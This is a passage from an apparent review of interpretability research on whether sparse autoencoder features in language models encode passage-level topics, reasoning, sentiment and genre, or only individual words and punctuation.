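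The Arabic feature has the same weakness as the French neuron of Gurnee and colleagues, since each letter is recognisable as Arabic on its own. The feature for "the" is more informative because, like the Go neuron's response to "return", it must depend on the earlier text. It therefore carries information about the passage, but it is inactive on almost all the other words of a mathematical proof.

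Sparsity favors features that combine a word with a topic. An SAE could represent "the" in a biology text with two active features, one for the word and one for biology, or with a single feature for the combination. Using one feature is sparser, but combining words with topics requires a larger dictionary. For 100 common words and 50 topics, an SAE needs only 150 separate features but 5,000 combined ones. The combined features would fit in a dictionary of 16,000 but not in one of 500.

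Bricken and colleagues also saw features divide as dictionaries grew, which they call feature splitting. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters in base64, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The first two depend on the kind of token as well as the context. If topic features split the same way, a larger dictionary could have more features that carry topical information and fewer that stay active throughout a passage.

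Dictionaries for larger models also contain features with very simple labels. Gemma Scope is Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes labels for their features. In the dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, feature 11795 is labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". Bhalla and colleagues quote this label and another, "Sentence endings or periods", to motivate their own method, which trains features to agree across neighbouring tokens.

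They also list labels from a Matryoshka SAE trained without that requirement, including "medical research studies", "court case names" and "psychological concepts". They chose the first two labels to illustrate a problem and the others to match concepts they wanted to steer, so neither set shows how common such features are. Finding that out would require examining every feature in a dictionary. A label also doesn't show whether its feature stays active throughout a passage.

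### Reasoning or the words that go with it

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features respond to step-by-step reasoning in a passage or only to words that tend to accompany it. Earlier studies had looked for reasoning features by comparing feature activity on reasoning text with activity on other text, and steering with some of these features made models reason at greater length. But reasoning text also contains many words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature for "wait" would look like a reasoning feature in this comparison. Strengthening it would also make a model write "wait" more often and perhaps produce longer answers.

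Ma and colleagues first selected candidate reasoning features in the usual way. One collection of reasoning texts contained worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and another contained answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The researchers cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activity in each text. They then subtracted each feature's average on the comparison texts from its average on the reasoning texts, divided by the standard deviation to get Cohen's *d*, and kept the 100 features with the highest values. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection.

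Next they found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web texts. In some versions of the test, they put three of these tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for random words. In others, they inserted short phrases or added the words that usually come before the token. They classified each candidate by its largest response in any version.

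The main results cover 14 of the combinations, from two sizes of Gemma 3 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Across all 1,400 candidates, the inserted words had a large effect (*d* of at least 0.8) on 44 per cent, a small or medium effect on 30 per cent, and a negligible effect on 26 per cent. The abstract's range of 45 to 90 per cent of candidates per combination includes effects as small as 0.2. For large effects alone, the range is 23 to 66 per cent.

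A feature that responds strongly to "wait" may still depend on context. The test uses only the highest activity in each text, so a feature that stayed moderately active throughout a worked solution and also jumped at "wait" would count as token-driven. Still, if inserting a few words into an unrelated web page strongly activates a feature, its activity is poor evidence that the page contains reasoning.

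The researchers then examined 248 of the candidates that had not responded to inserted words. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of each feature's activity, and it proposed what the feature detects. It then tried to produce two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original reasoning examples, and a paraphrase of a reasoning text on which activity stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal framing of a problem, such as "We are given".

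This test is hard to pass. The process could stop after three counterexamples of each kind, and features for many ordinary concepts might also fail against an opponent that can keep trying. Failing also doesn't show that a feature is a word detector. A feature that responds to formal explanatory writing in many different wordings isn't a reasoning feature, but it could encode genre or style, which are also properties of passages.

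Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cue words. They model the hidden state on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait" and $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of wording and organising an argument. They assume an ideal dictionary with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ then reduces every activity by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue has all of its strength $a$ in one direction, whereas the varied part is spread over $k-1$ directions with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each.

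With $a = b = 1$, 100 varied directions and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue's activity falls from 1 to 0.7. The varied directions have a typical size of 0.1, so one must reach three times that to exceed the threshold of 0.3. According to the theorem, the SAE keeps less than 0.3 per cent of the varied part, measured by squared length.

The theorem concerns what the texts have in common, and the cue is the only common element by assumption. The argument could apply to topics as well, since a text about plants can continue in countless ways. But if all texts about plant biology share a direction for the topic itself, that direction takes the place of $v_1$ and the SAE keeps it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an SAE will find topics or words. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

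They also steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three candidates, and accuracy never rose. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The abstract calls the changes minimal, which hardly fits the fall to 13.6 per cent. That score is below what guessing among four answers would give, so the steering may have garbled the output.

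All of these tests examine one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. The same could be true of topics, where it is easier to test because well-established methods already find topics by adding things up.

### From word counts to feature counts

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without any labels. The classic method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), ignores word order and assumes that every document mixes a fixed set of topics. Document $d$ has proportions $\theta_d$, for example three quarters plant biology and one quarter tax law. Topic $k$ has a distribution $\beta_k$ over the vocabulary, in which "leaf" might be common for plant biology and rare for tax law. LDA assumes that each word was generated by randomly drawing a topic from the document's proportions, then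 a word from that topic's distribution. Fitting the model means finding the proportions and distributions that best account for the words in the documents.

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, keep this model but replace the words with SAE features. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B and apply a ready-made Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 features, to the hidden states at layer 10. LDA needs counts, whereas features have graded activities, so they count the tokens on which a feature is strongly active:

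$$c_{d,i} = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\{\alpha_i(x_{d,j}) > q_i\}$$

Here $\alpha_i(x_{d,j})$ is the activity of feature $i$ at token $j$ of document $d$, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each feature has its own threshold $q_i$, set so that only the top fifth of its nonzero activities in the SAE's training data exceed it. A language model then filters out features that seem spurious or irrelevant to topics, such as grammatical ones. The remaining counts take the place of word counts:

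$$\beta_k \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta), \qquad \theta_d \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad c_d \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_d\,\beta,\ N_d)$$

The Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of proportions that add up to 1, and $N_d$ is the document's total feature count. Suppose there are only three features: plant words, scientific prose and legal terms. The plant-biology topic gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the tax-law topic gives them 0, 0.2 and 0.8. In a document that is three quarters plant biology and one quarter tax law, plant words should make up 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 37.5 per cent of the count. The other two features should make up 35 and 27.5 per cent. If the total count is 200, the expected counts are 75, 70 and 55.

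Zheng and colleagues describe a topic by listing the published labels of its most heavily weighted features, or by having a language model summarise the list in one sentence. They adapt two newer topic models, ETM and BERTopic, in a similar way.

These topic models use ordinary features, but not a representative sample of the dictionary, because the filter removes grammatical features before the counts are passed to the topic model. It would probably remove the feature for "The" at the start of sentences. Counting also discards position, so a feature active on 20 consecutive tokens has the same count as one active on 20 tokens scattered over several pages.

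### Judging topics in pairs

Topics made of words are hard to compare with topics made of feature labels, because the usual measures require both models to share a vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues therefore pick a document at random, take the main topics that each of two models assigns to it, and ask GPT-4.1 which set better captures the document. They make 100 of these comparisons for each pair of models in each collection, which comes to 2,800 per collection for eight models.

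The wins and losses then give each model a score $E$, on the scale that chess players know as Elo, such that

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{m'} - E_m)/400}}$$

The average score is 1,500, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. The scores for LDA with words and LDA with features were as follows.

| Collection | Words, as a list | Features, as a list | Words, summarised | Features, summarised |
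|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 1580 | 1613 | 1514 | 1614 |
| Summaries of US bills | 1763 | 1571 | 1578 | 1638 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1575 | 1641 | 1551 | 1628 |
| Business reviews | 1644 | 1715 | 1627 | 1621 |
| News articles | 1552 | 1576 | 1489 | 1590 |
| Short Reddit comments | 1442 | 1728 | 1452 | 1630 |
| Poems | 1573 | 1662 | 1522 | 1536 |
| Short stories | 1545 | 1813 | 1439 | 1674 |

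Across all three pairs of models and both kinds of description, features beat words in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was largest for comments, poems and stories. On the stories, features led by 268 points, which means the judge preferred the list of feature labels to the list of words about 82 per cent of the time. Features lost most clearly on the bills, where exact legal keywords described a document better than somewhat vague feature labels.

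A judge may find labels easier to read than lists of words. The summaries partly control for this, because a language model turns both kinds of list into a sentence. With summaries, the lead of features over words shrinks from 89 points to 14 on the poems, so much of that lead probably came from the wording, but it remains large on the comments and stories. Zheng and colleagues also had 68 people rank descriptions of Wikipedia articles and poems. The participants' rankings of the models agreed well with GPT-4.1's, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95.

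For passage-level features, it matters more whether features find topics that word counts miss. To test this, Zheng and colleagues measured how strongly the two LDA models' topics correlate across documents. On the bills and the Wikipedia articles, more than 70 per cent of the feature-based topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a word-based one, so they were largely the same topics with new descriptions. On the Reddit comments and the poems, nearly all correlations were below 0.5, and the researchers conclude that the topics there are new. For example, in a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, both models picked out religion as a topic, but only the feature-based one picked out race and cultural identity.

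Word detectors could produce these new topics without any passage-level features. A feature for flowers that responds separately to "rose", "tulip" and "daisy" is a word detector, but its count combines evidence that ordinary LDA has to learn from three different words. That should help most in short texts, where few words occur more than once. A feature for "the" in religious verse, which does depend on context, would also help. The experiments don't separate the contributions of these two kinds of feature.

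Zheng and colleagues also steer with whole topics. They add up the directions of all features, weighted by $\beta_k$, to get one direction for topic $k$. They then replace the hidden state's component along this direction with a fixed amount. With a topic about college and professional sport and the prompt "A text about", a weak setting produced a description of a book on local history, while stronger settings produced readable text about the NBA draft and college basketball. In this example, a weighted sum of ordinary features changed the subject of the output, as one would want a topic feature to do. This doesn't show that any single feature in the sum would have done the same.

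### Features as document embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, usually so that a computer can compare it with other texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) build one from the token-level features of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. For each feature, they keep only its highest activity at any token in the document. The embedding has 65,536 numbers, most of which have a readable label.

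Researchers tested the method on collections of text with known differences. For each collection, they looked for features that occurred in a larger share of its documents than of the others'. For answers rewritten in a casual tone, the top feature was labelled as slang and informal speech. For descriptions of action films, it was labelled as the plot developments and confrontations of action films. The method didn't always work. The top feature for musicals was labelled "Constructing or developing a creative scenario". GPT-5 rated how closely the top five labels matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The ratings averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones.

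Single features did fairly well here, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues. Both studies use a feature's highest activity in a text, and by that measure a slang feature that fires only on "gonna" would distinguish casual answers from formal ones very well. That is enough for Jiang and colleagues, who aim to analyse collections of text, but it doesn't show that the model represents casual tone throughout the answer.

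Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, go further and derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model. They assume that a document's embedding $D$ is a sum of many contributions plus noise. As in LDA, each contribution belongs to a topic drawn from the document's proportions, but it is a vector instead of a word. If the contributions are very many and very small, and those of one topic all point the same way, the sum simplifies to $D = Wa + \varepsilon$. Column $k$ of $W$ is the direction of topic $k$, $a_k$ is its total strength and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. To find the most probable strengths for a given embedding, one then has to minimise

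$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \geq 0$$

This is the objective of the early SAEs. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the penalty $\gamma$ comes from assuming that large total strengths are improbable.

The correspondence is a little looser than the title suggests. At one point, the derivation needs a parameter $\kappa$ to be large, so that the strengths in a document closely follow its topic proportions. But at the end, Girrbach and Akata set $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the SAE objective, and the strengths can then differ widely from the proportions.

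The equation works for any vector $D$. Its components are likely to be themes if $D$ is the embedding of a document, but one of them may well be a capitalised first word if $D$ is the hidden state at "The". So the equation doesn't show that an SAE trained on tokens finds topics. Girrbach and Akata also conclude that features are thematic components that jointly explain an embedding, and that single features may work poorly for steering. The steering by Zheng and colleagues is compatible with this, because it uses a weighted sum of many features.

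In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) also train SAEs on document embeddings, in a method they call MonoTM. An embedding model turns each document, up to 32,768 tokens long, into one vector of 4,096 numbers. They train separate SAEs for each document collection and fit LDA to the feature activities. They then match the resulting topics with the categories people had assigned to the documents and measure the agreement with an F1 score.

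On newsgroup posts, features scored 0.68, compared with 0.37 for LDA on words and 0.58 for the best of the other topic models. On scientific abstracts, features led words by less, 0.58 to 0.51. On Reuters news reports, words scored slightly higher (0.34 to 0.32) when common categories were given more weight, but features scored slightly higher when all categories were weighted equally. Joh and Yu averaged their own results over a range of settings they had found to work well on these same collections, which may have inflated those results slightly.

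These results are evidence about embeddings, not about the hidden states of individual tokens. Each document has only one vector, so every feature describes the whole document and can't switch on and off within it. A feature for medical vocabulary would be very hard to tell apart from a feature for the subject of medicine. Embedding models are also usually trained to give related texts similar vectors, which directly rewards them for encoding topics. Finding topics in these vectors doesn't show that an SAE would find them in an ordinary language model's hidden states for words like "the" or "by".

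Joh and Yu labelled features automatically and counted a label as reliable if it had a high interpretability score. When they raised the number of active features per newsgroup post from 8 to 32, in a dictionary of 2,048, the share of features with a reliable label fell from 35 to 14 per cent, while the F1 score for topics rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Keeping only the features with reliable labels generally made the topic estimates worse.

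So features can contribute to a topic without having a clear meaning of their own. In the Reuters reports, some features were strongly associated with a topic but had unreliable labels. Joh and Yu sorted these features by keywords in their labels, a rough method, and found that 71 per cent seemed to reflect the format, register or numbers of financial news. Such features help to identify a report on company earnings, although they reflect how it is written rather than its subject.

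### If only the counts carry the topic

Suppose no single feature in a dictionary encodes plant biology, but a document's feature counts reliably identify it as the topic. One explanation is that the language model recognises individual words and the researcher gets the topic by adding up the counts. If so, a topic model built on features would show no more about how the language model represents a passage than one built on words. This explanation is sufficient where feature counts only recover topics that word counts also find, as is mostly the case for the bills and the Wikipedia articles.

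The model could also do the adding itself. Attention can average information from all earlier tokens, so a hidden state late in a passage could contain something like a running total of the plant words so far. Activity at single words such as "the" could show whether it does, but document counts can't, because they would be the same either way.

A third possibility is that the model does have a direction for plant biology, but the SAE has split it among features for particular words in biological texts. Each feature would be active on only one word, and their sum would recover the topic. Comparing the features' directions could test this. If the dictionary has features for "the" in biology and "the" in law, their directions should differ mostly by topic, and the difference between "of" in biology and "of" in law should point roughly the same way. If such differences agree across many words,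 the model probably has a common direction for the topic, which the SAE has split up. If they don't, the topic is more likely to exist only in the sum.

Under this third explanation, some trivial labels would also be incomplete. A labeller who sees a feature active on "the" in twenty excerpts will naturally call it a feature for "the", even if all twenty come from biology textbooks. A search of the labels for "biology" would then miss the feature, although it helps encode the topic. To notice the link to biology, the labeller has to compare the excerpts with others that contain "the" in a different context.

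## Where in a passage the model stores what the passage is about

A model could represent a passage's topic in the hidden state at every token, or it could gather the topic at a few tokens and look it up there when needed. Attention can use the hidden states of earlier tokens, so information stored at a comma can affect a prediction several sentences later.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

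Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They took the hidden states at adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" in made-up film reviews and looked for the direction that separates favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones. They tried five methods, the simplest of which subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's, and all five gave similar directions.

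The researchers used activation patching to find where the model stores sentiment. This method requires two prompts of the same length that differ in a few key words. The researchers run the model on the first prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the second prompt, but replace the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the output for the first prompt, that place carries information the answer depends on.

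One set of prompts tells a short story in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model should score "excited" above "nervous". Tigges and colleagues swapped the information that attention passes on from chosen tokens, but kept the attention pattern fixed so that later tokens drew on the same positions as before. Swapping the full statements of preference reduced the correct word's lead by 75 per cent. Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent, and swapping only the commas by 37 per cent. The commas, which have no sentiment of their own, therefore mattered about as much here as the phrases before them.

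Inserting more irrelevant text after each statement, for example about a red hat, made the full stops matter more relative to the phrases before them. With nothing inserted, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens, they had 1.15 times the effect.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, each one sentence long. They kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction from the model's hidden states. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. They conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution goes through the commas. The share is only about a quarter when measured by the correct answer's lead over the incorrect one, which fell by 71 per cent with removal at every token and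 18 per cent with removal only at commas. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect. These results don't establish that commas are special, because removing the sentiment direction at an equal number of words like "the" might have a similar effect.

The researchers derived the sentiment direction from adjectives, but it also mattered at commas. One feature could therefore be active both on "wonderful" and at the end of the clause that contains it. However, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, because the direction found can vary with the data and how the probe was trained.

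Full stops seem to store more than sentiment. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the hidden state at a full stop encodes summary information about the preceding sentence, beyond what is present at other tokens.

### Rebuilding the earlier text from one token

Nikolaou and colleagues left open how easily anyone can recover the earlier text from one token's hidden state. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured this for different kinds of tokens. They combined a token's hidden states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the preceding text from it. The score of token $i$ is

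$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the copy gives the actual preceding text a high probability.

On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest. The earlier words in the photosynthesis sentence should therefore be easier to rebuild from "the" than from "process".

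Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use such minor words to gather memory or overall meaning. A simpler explanation is that the model needs context at these words to predict the next token. The word after "the" is usually a noun or adjective that depends heavily on the topic, while the token after a noun is often "of" or a comma. Under this explanation, the model uses the context at "the" immediately rather than saving it for later. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. It also measures how well the copy recovers the wording, and a topic can be easy to read from a hidden state even if the exact words are not.

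To test whether models depend on these tokens, the researchers deleted them from two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. BABILong scatters the facts needed for an answer through long, unrelated text, up to 4,000 tokens in this test. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Deleted tokens | Loss on MMLU | Loss on BABILong |
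|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.6 to 1.5 | up to 3.4 (one model gained 0.1) |
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Common function words | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| Function words and punctuation | 4.0 to 7.9 | 4.4 to 9.8 |
| Only tokens GPT-4o considered safe to delete | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take these losses as support for the idea that models store context at such tokens, but the changes to the text could also cause losses. A sentence without "in" and "on" may be ambiguous, and even GPT-4o's careful deletions produce text unlike most of a model's training data. On BABILong, those careful deletions hurt two of the four models more than deleting all function words and punctuation did, which is hard to explain if the damage comes only from losing places to store context. Deleting the articles did little harm, although determiners were among the tokens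 from which context was easiest to recover. Perhaps a model stores the same context at other tokens when there are no articles.

### Large differences between models

Altering a model's activity at punctuation marks avoids this problem because the text stays the same. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* with GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first trained each model further on puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

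Researchers set the hidden states at all full stops and the question mark to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, these tokens were necessary in that layer. They also kept the hidden states at only these tokens and set all others to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation was sufficient. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma.

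Much of the GPT-2 result depends on the question mark, which alone was enough in the last five layers. But the question mark is the last token in these puzzles, and a language model normally computes its answer from the last token, so the relevant information should be there by the later layers whatever that token is.

Full stops are a better test. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the first full stop with the one from another puzzle, then asked the model about the other puzzle's first sentence. In DeepSeek, about 60 per cent of answers followed the other puzzle when the swap was made in layer 4, compared with about 20 per cent in most other layers. The effect also peaked in layer 4 in GPT-2. Swapping the words of the first sentence without the full stop had a strong effect in the earliest layers, but this effect had dropped sharply by layer 4 in both models. This suggests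 that information moves from the words of a sentence to its full stop within the first few layers. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had a negligible effect.

The extra training may partly explain the difference. Chauhan and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's weights but only small added components in the other two models, so GPT-2 could adapt more to puzzles in which each full stop ends one fact or rule. They themselves suggest that it may matter how much text each model can process, or that Gemma learned from a larger model's outputs.

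Setting hidden states to zero is also a crude intervention. In layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when only the question mark's hidden state was kept, but badly when only the full stops' hidden states were zeroed, even though the second condition keeps far more information. Chauhan and colleagues think the other tokens dilute the question mark's contribution. If so, low accuracy doesn't prove that the necessary information was missing.

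These differences matter for SAE research because much of it, including work by Bhalla and colleagues, uses small Gemma models, and a pattern found in GPT-2 or Pythia may not exist in them.

### Genre in the average of a paragraph

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simple classifier can predict a text's genre from the activity of Mistral-7B. They used two collections of texts. For the first, the model wrote texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided these into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then removed wrongly labelled chunks. The genre could change within a text. In a story about an inventor, for example, one paragraph describing his machine counted as explanatory. The second collection contained about 23,000 web texts in eight categories,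 including news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the model's activity over the whole chunk or text and trained standard classifiers on 80 per cent of the examples. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. The best classifiers reached 0.98 on the first collection and 0.71 on the second, and scores were generally higher in deeper layers.

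As a control, they trained the same classifiers on activity from a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, which gave lower scores on both collections. They conclude that their classifiers rely on real representations of genre. This control is useful because a random network's average activity still depends on which words a text contains, so it works as a rough word count. But a random network's vectors don't reflect which words are similar. In a trained network, "stir" and "whisk" probably have similar vectors before attention adds any context, so training the classifiers on the average of those initial vectors would be a stricter control.

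The high score on the first collection may also be partly due to how the researchers split the data. Each prompt produced almost six chunks on average. If chunks from one story ended up in both the training and the test data, a classifier could do well partly by recognising the story.

The study finds genre information more easily in some layers than in others, but it can't show where in a paragraph that information is, because a moderate signal at every token can produce the same average as a strong signal at a few punctuation marks.

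### What a paragraph break contains

The blank line between two paragraphs is also a token, or part of one. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to decode the next paragraph from the hidden states at that token, using Llama 3.2 3B and texts the model had written.

One method copies the hidden states at the paragraph break, from all layers, into the same model running on an otherwise empty prompt. The model then continues writing with only the information from that token. A second method trains a linear map from the activations at the break to an embedding of the next paragraph, then converts the predicted embedding back into text.

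The researchers measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the decoded text and the real paragraph. The average was 0.43 for copying and 0.55 for the linear map. An empty prompt gave 0.20, or 0.50 when followed by the first five tokens of the real paragraph. Even when the model had all the preceding text and wrote the paragraph again, the similarity was only 0.82.

The generated texts matched the original's subject more often than its details. GPT-4o-mini judged the linear map's text to be in at least a related field in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for copying and 4 per cent for the empty prompt. But only 3 per cent of the linear map's texts, and 15 per cent of those produced by copying, shared supporting facts with the original. For one paragraph about migraine triggers, the linear map produced general advice on migraine, and copying produced advice on sleep.

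Pochinkov and colleagues interpret this as limited planning, but since consecutive paragraphs usually have the same subject, the break may only carry the subject of the text so far. Either way, this is evidence that a single token can carry passage-level information. The copying method also shows that the model can sometimes use this information.

To find out when the model starts to represent the next topic, the researchers switched to Gemma 2 9B and used pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They applied the copying method to each token within ten positions of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The prompt in a related experiment had asked for both topics at the start. If the prompts here did too, the model could have represented the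 second topic throughout the first paragraph, but it seems to have started only at the break.

However, the copying method could miss a topic that is already present. A model that starts from a hidden state in the middle of a sentence about blockchain will normally finish that sentence, whatever else the hidden state contains. A probe trained on the hidden states of these earlier tokens might still detect the topic of Mayan architecture.

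The researchers also replaced ordinary tokens near the boundary with a paragraph break. Doing this five tokens before the real boundary gave a similarity of 0.45, much higher than for the original tokens. The results varied widely, and the researchers conclude that a break can trigger the next topic in some cases but not in general.

### Cause, contrast and condition

Activation patching can also locate the parts of a model that handle a discourse relation. Miao and Kan applied the idea to individual connections between a model's components, comparing "Bob is hungry so" with "Bob is hungry but". They estimated each connection's effect on the answer, which is much faster than running the model again for every connection, and ranked the connections by that effect. The highest-ranked connections carry the difference between result and contrast, and together they form the circuit.

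This method identifies parts of the network but doesn't establish where in a text the model stores the relation. The two prompts differ only in their last token, the connective, so any difference in how the model processes them must begin there. Testing whether the relation is also available at the next full stop would require continuing both prompts with the same clause and patching at the full stop.

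Chauhan and colleagues varied the position and the layer for conditional rules. They took a rule such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy" and replaced the hidden state at "happy" with the hidden state at "great" from another puzzle. When they did this in GPT-2's first layer, about half of the answers changed to match the replacement. From layer 6 onwards, only about 5 per cent did. Apparently, attention had already carried the word's content to other tokens by then, so the later layers no longer depended on its position.

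For rules of the form "All blue things are nice", the measured effect of swapping the last word was at least about 40 per cent in every layer of every model. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the models return to the word in every layer. But the measured effect hardly changed between layers in DeepSeek and Gemma, and random guessing among three answers would give 33 per cent, so a swap with little real effect could produce much the same result.

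Both swaps changed the content of a rule but not its form. They are therefore evidence of where a model stores what follows from a condition, but not of where it represents that the relation is conditional.

### Held throughout or looked up when needed

For a property such as a speaker's mood to be present throughout a passage, attention has to bring it in at every token. Attention might instead bring it in only at the tokens where the mood affects the prediction.

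The stories about John and Mark give an example of the model looking up information from an earlier token. In Pythia 2.8B, Tigges and colleagues found attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) that attended mainly to the comma after John's preference. These heads tended to write information to the second mention of "John" and to "feels", the tokens just before the model has to predict his mood. The tokens in between, which describe the invitation, may also have held information about his mood.

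A model's persona may be stored differently. Der and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as evidence that signals related to persona are spread across many tokens. This would make sense, because a persona or a cheerful tone affects almost every word choice, whereas John's opinion of parties matters only when the story returns to him. A passage's topic probably falls between these two cases, since it affects most nouns but few other words.

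One could test whether later tokens carry the topic themselves or the model looks it up where it first appeared. This would involve measuring the topic's direction at every token, then blocking attention from later tokens to the place where the topic first appeared. The model should still be able to use the topic if the tokens in between carry it, but not if it has to look it up at the original place.

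### A passage-level feature that fires only at full stops

A feature that fires only at the full stop of the photosynthesis sentence could still encode plant biology. A full stop is the same token in a sentence about tax law, so if the feature fires at the full stop of sentences about plants but not of sentences about tax, the difference must come from the earlier text. Continuous activity is therefore good evidence that a feature encodes a passage's topic, but it isn't required.

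Features of this kind may be fairly common. Der and colleagues note that the conceptual features of ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* finds that features with long timescales tend to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. Bhalla and colleagues quote the label "Sentence endings or periods" as an example of a trivial feature. That label might be correct, or it might miss that the feature depends on the topic of the text, as a label for "the" can. Comparing the feature's activity at full stops in texts on different topics would show which.

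Common measures can also overlook such features. For example, a hypothetical feature might have an activity of 9 at the full stop and 0 on the eleven words before it. This jump would make it look token-level on a test of smoothness. Its average over the sentence would be only 0.75, because averaging weights every token equally. Taking the maximum preserves the 9, but a detector for the word "plants" could score just as high. Comparing activity only at full stops avoids both problems, because the token stays the same while the preceding passage changes.

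## Separating what the context predicts from what is new

In the photosynthesis sentence, the hidden state at "into" comes partly from the earlier words and partly from "into" itself. If researchers could separate the two parts, the part from the earlier words would be an obvious place to look for the topic. *Priors in Time* proposes a way to separate them. It first argues that ordinary SAEs are badly suited to the task because they treat each token as unrelated to the others.

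### How hidden states change along a text

The researchers began by measuring how hidden states depend on position and earlier text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One measure was intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which hidden states vary. They took the hidden states at position $t$ in many different texts, scaled each to length 1, and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. The dimension is the inverse of that average:

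$$d_t = \frac{1}{\text{average over } i \neq j \text{ of } \left(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\right)^2}$$

If the states are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 1/100 and the dimension is 100. If they all point the same way, the dimension is 1. In both models, the dimension rose steadily through the text.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled the order of the hidden states within each text. This produced a stationary surrogate, which is artificial data whose statistics are the same at every position. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly constant, so the rise depends on the order of the tokens.

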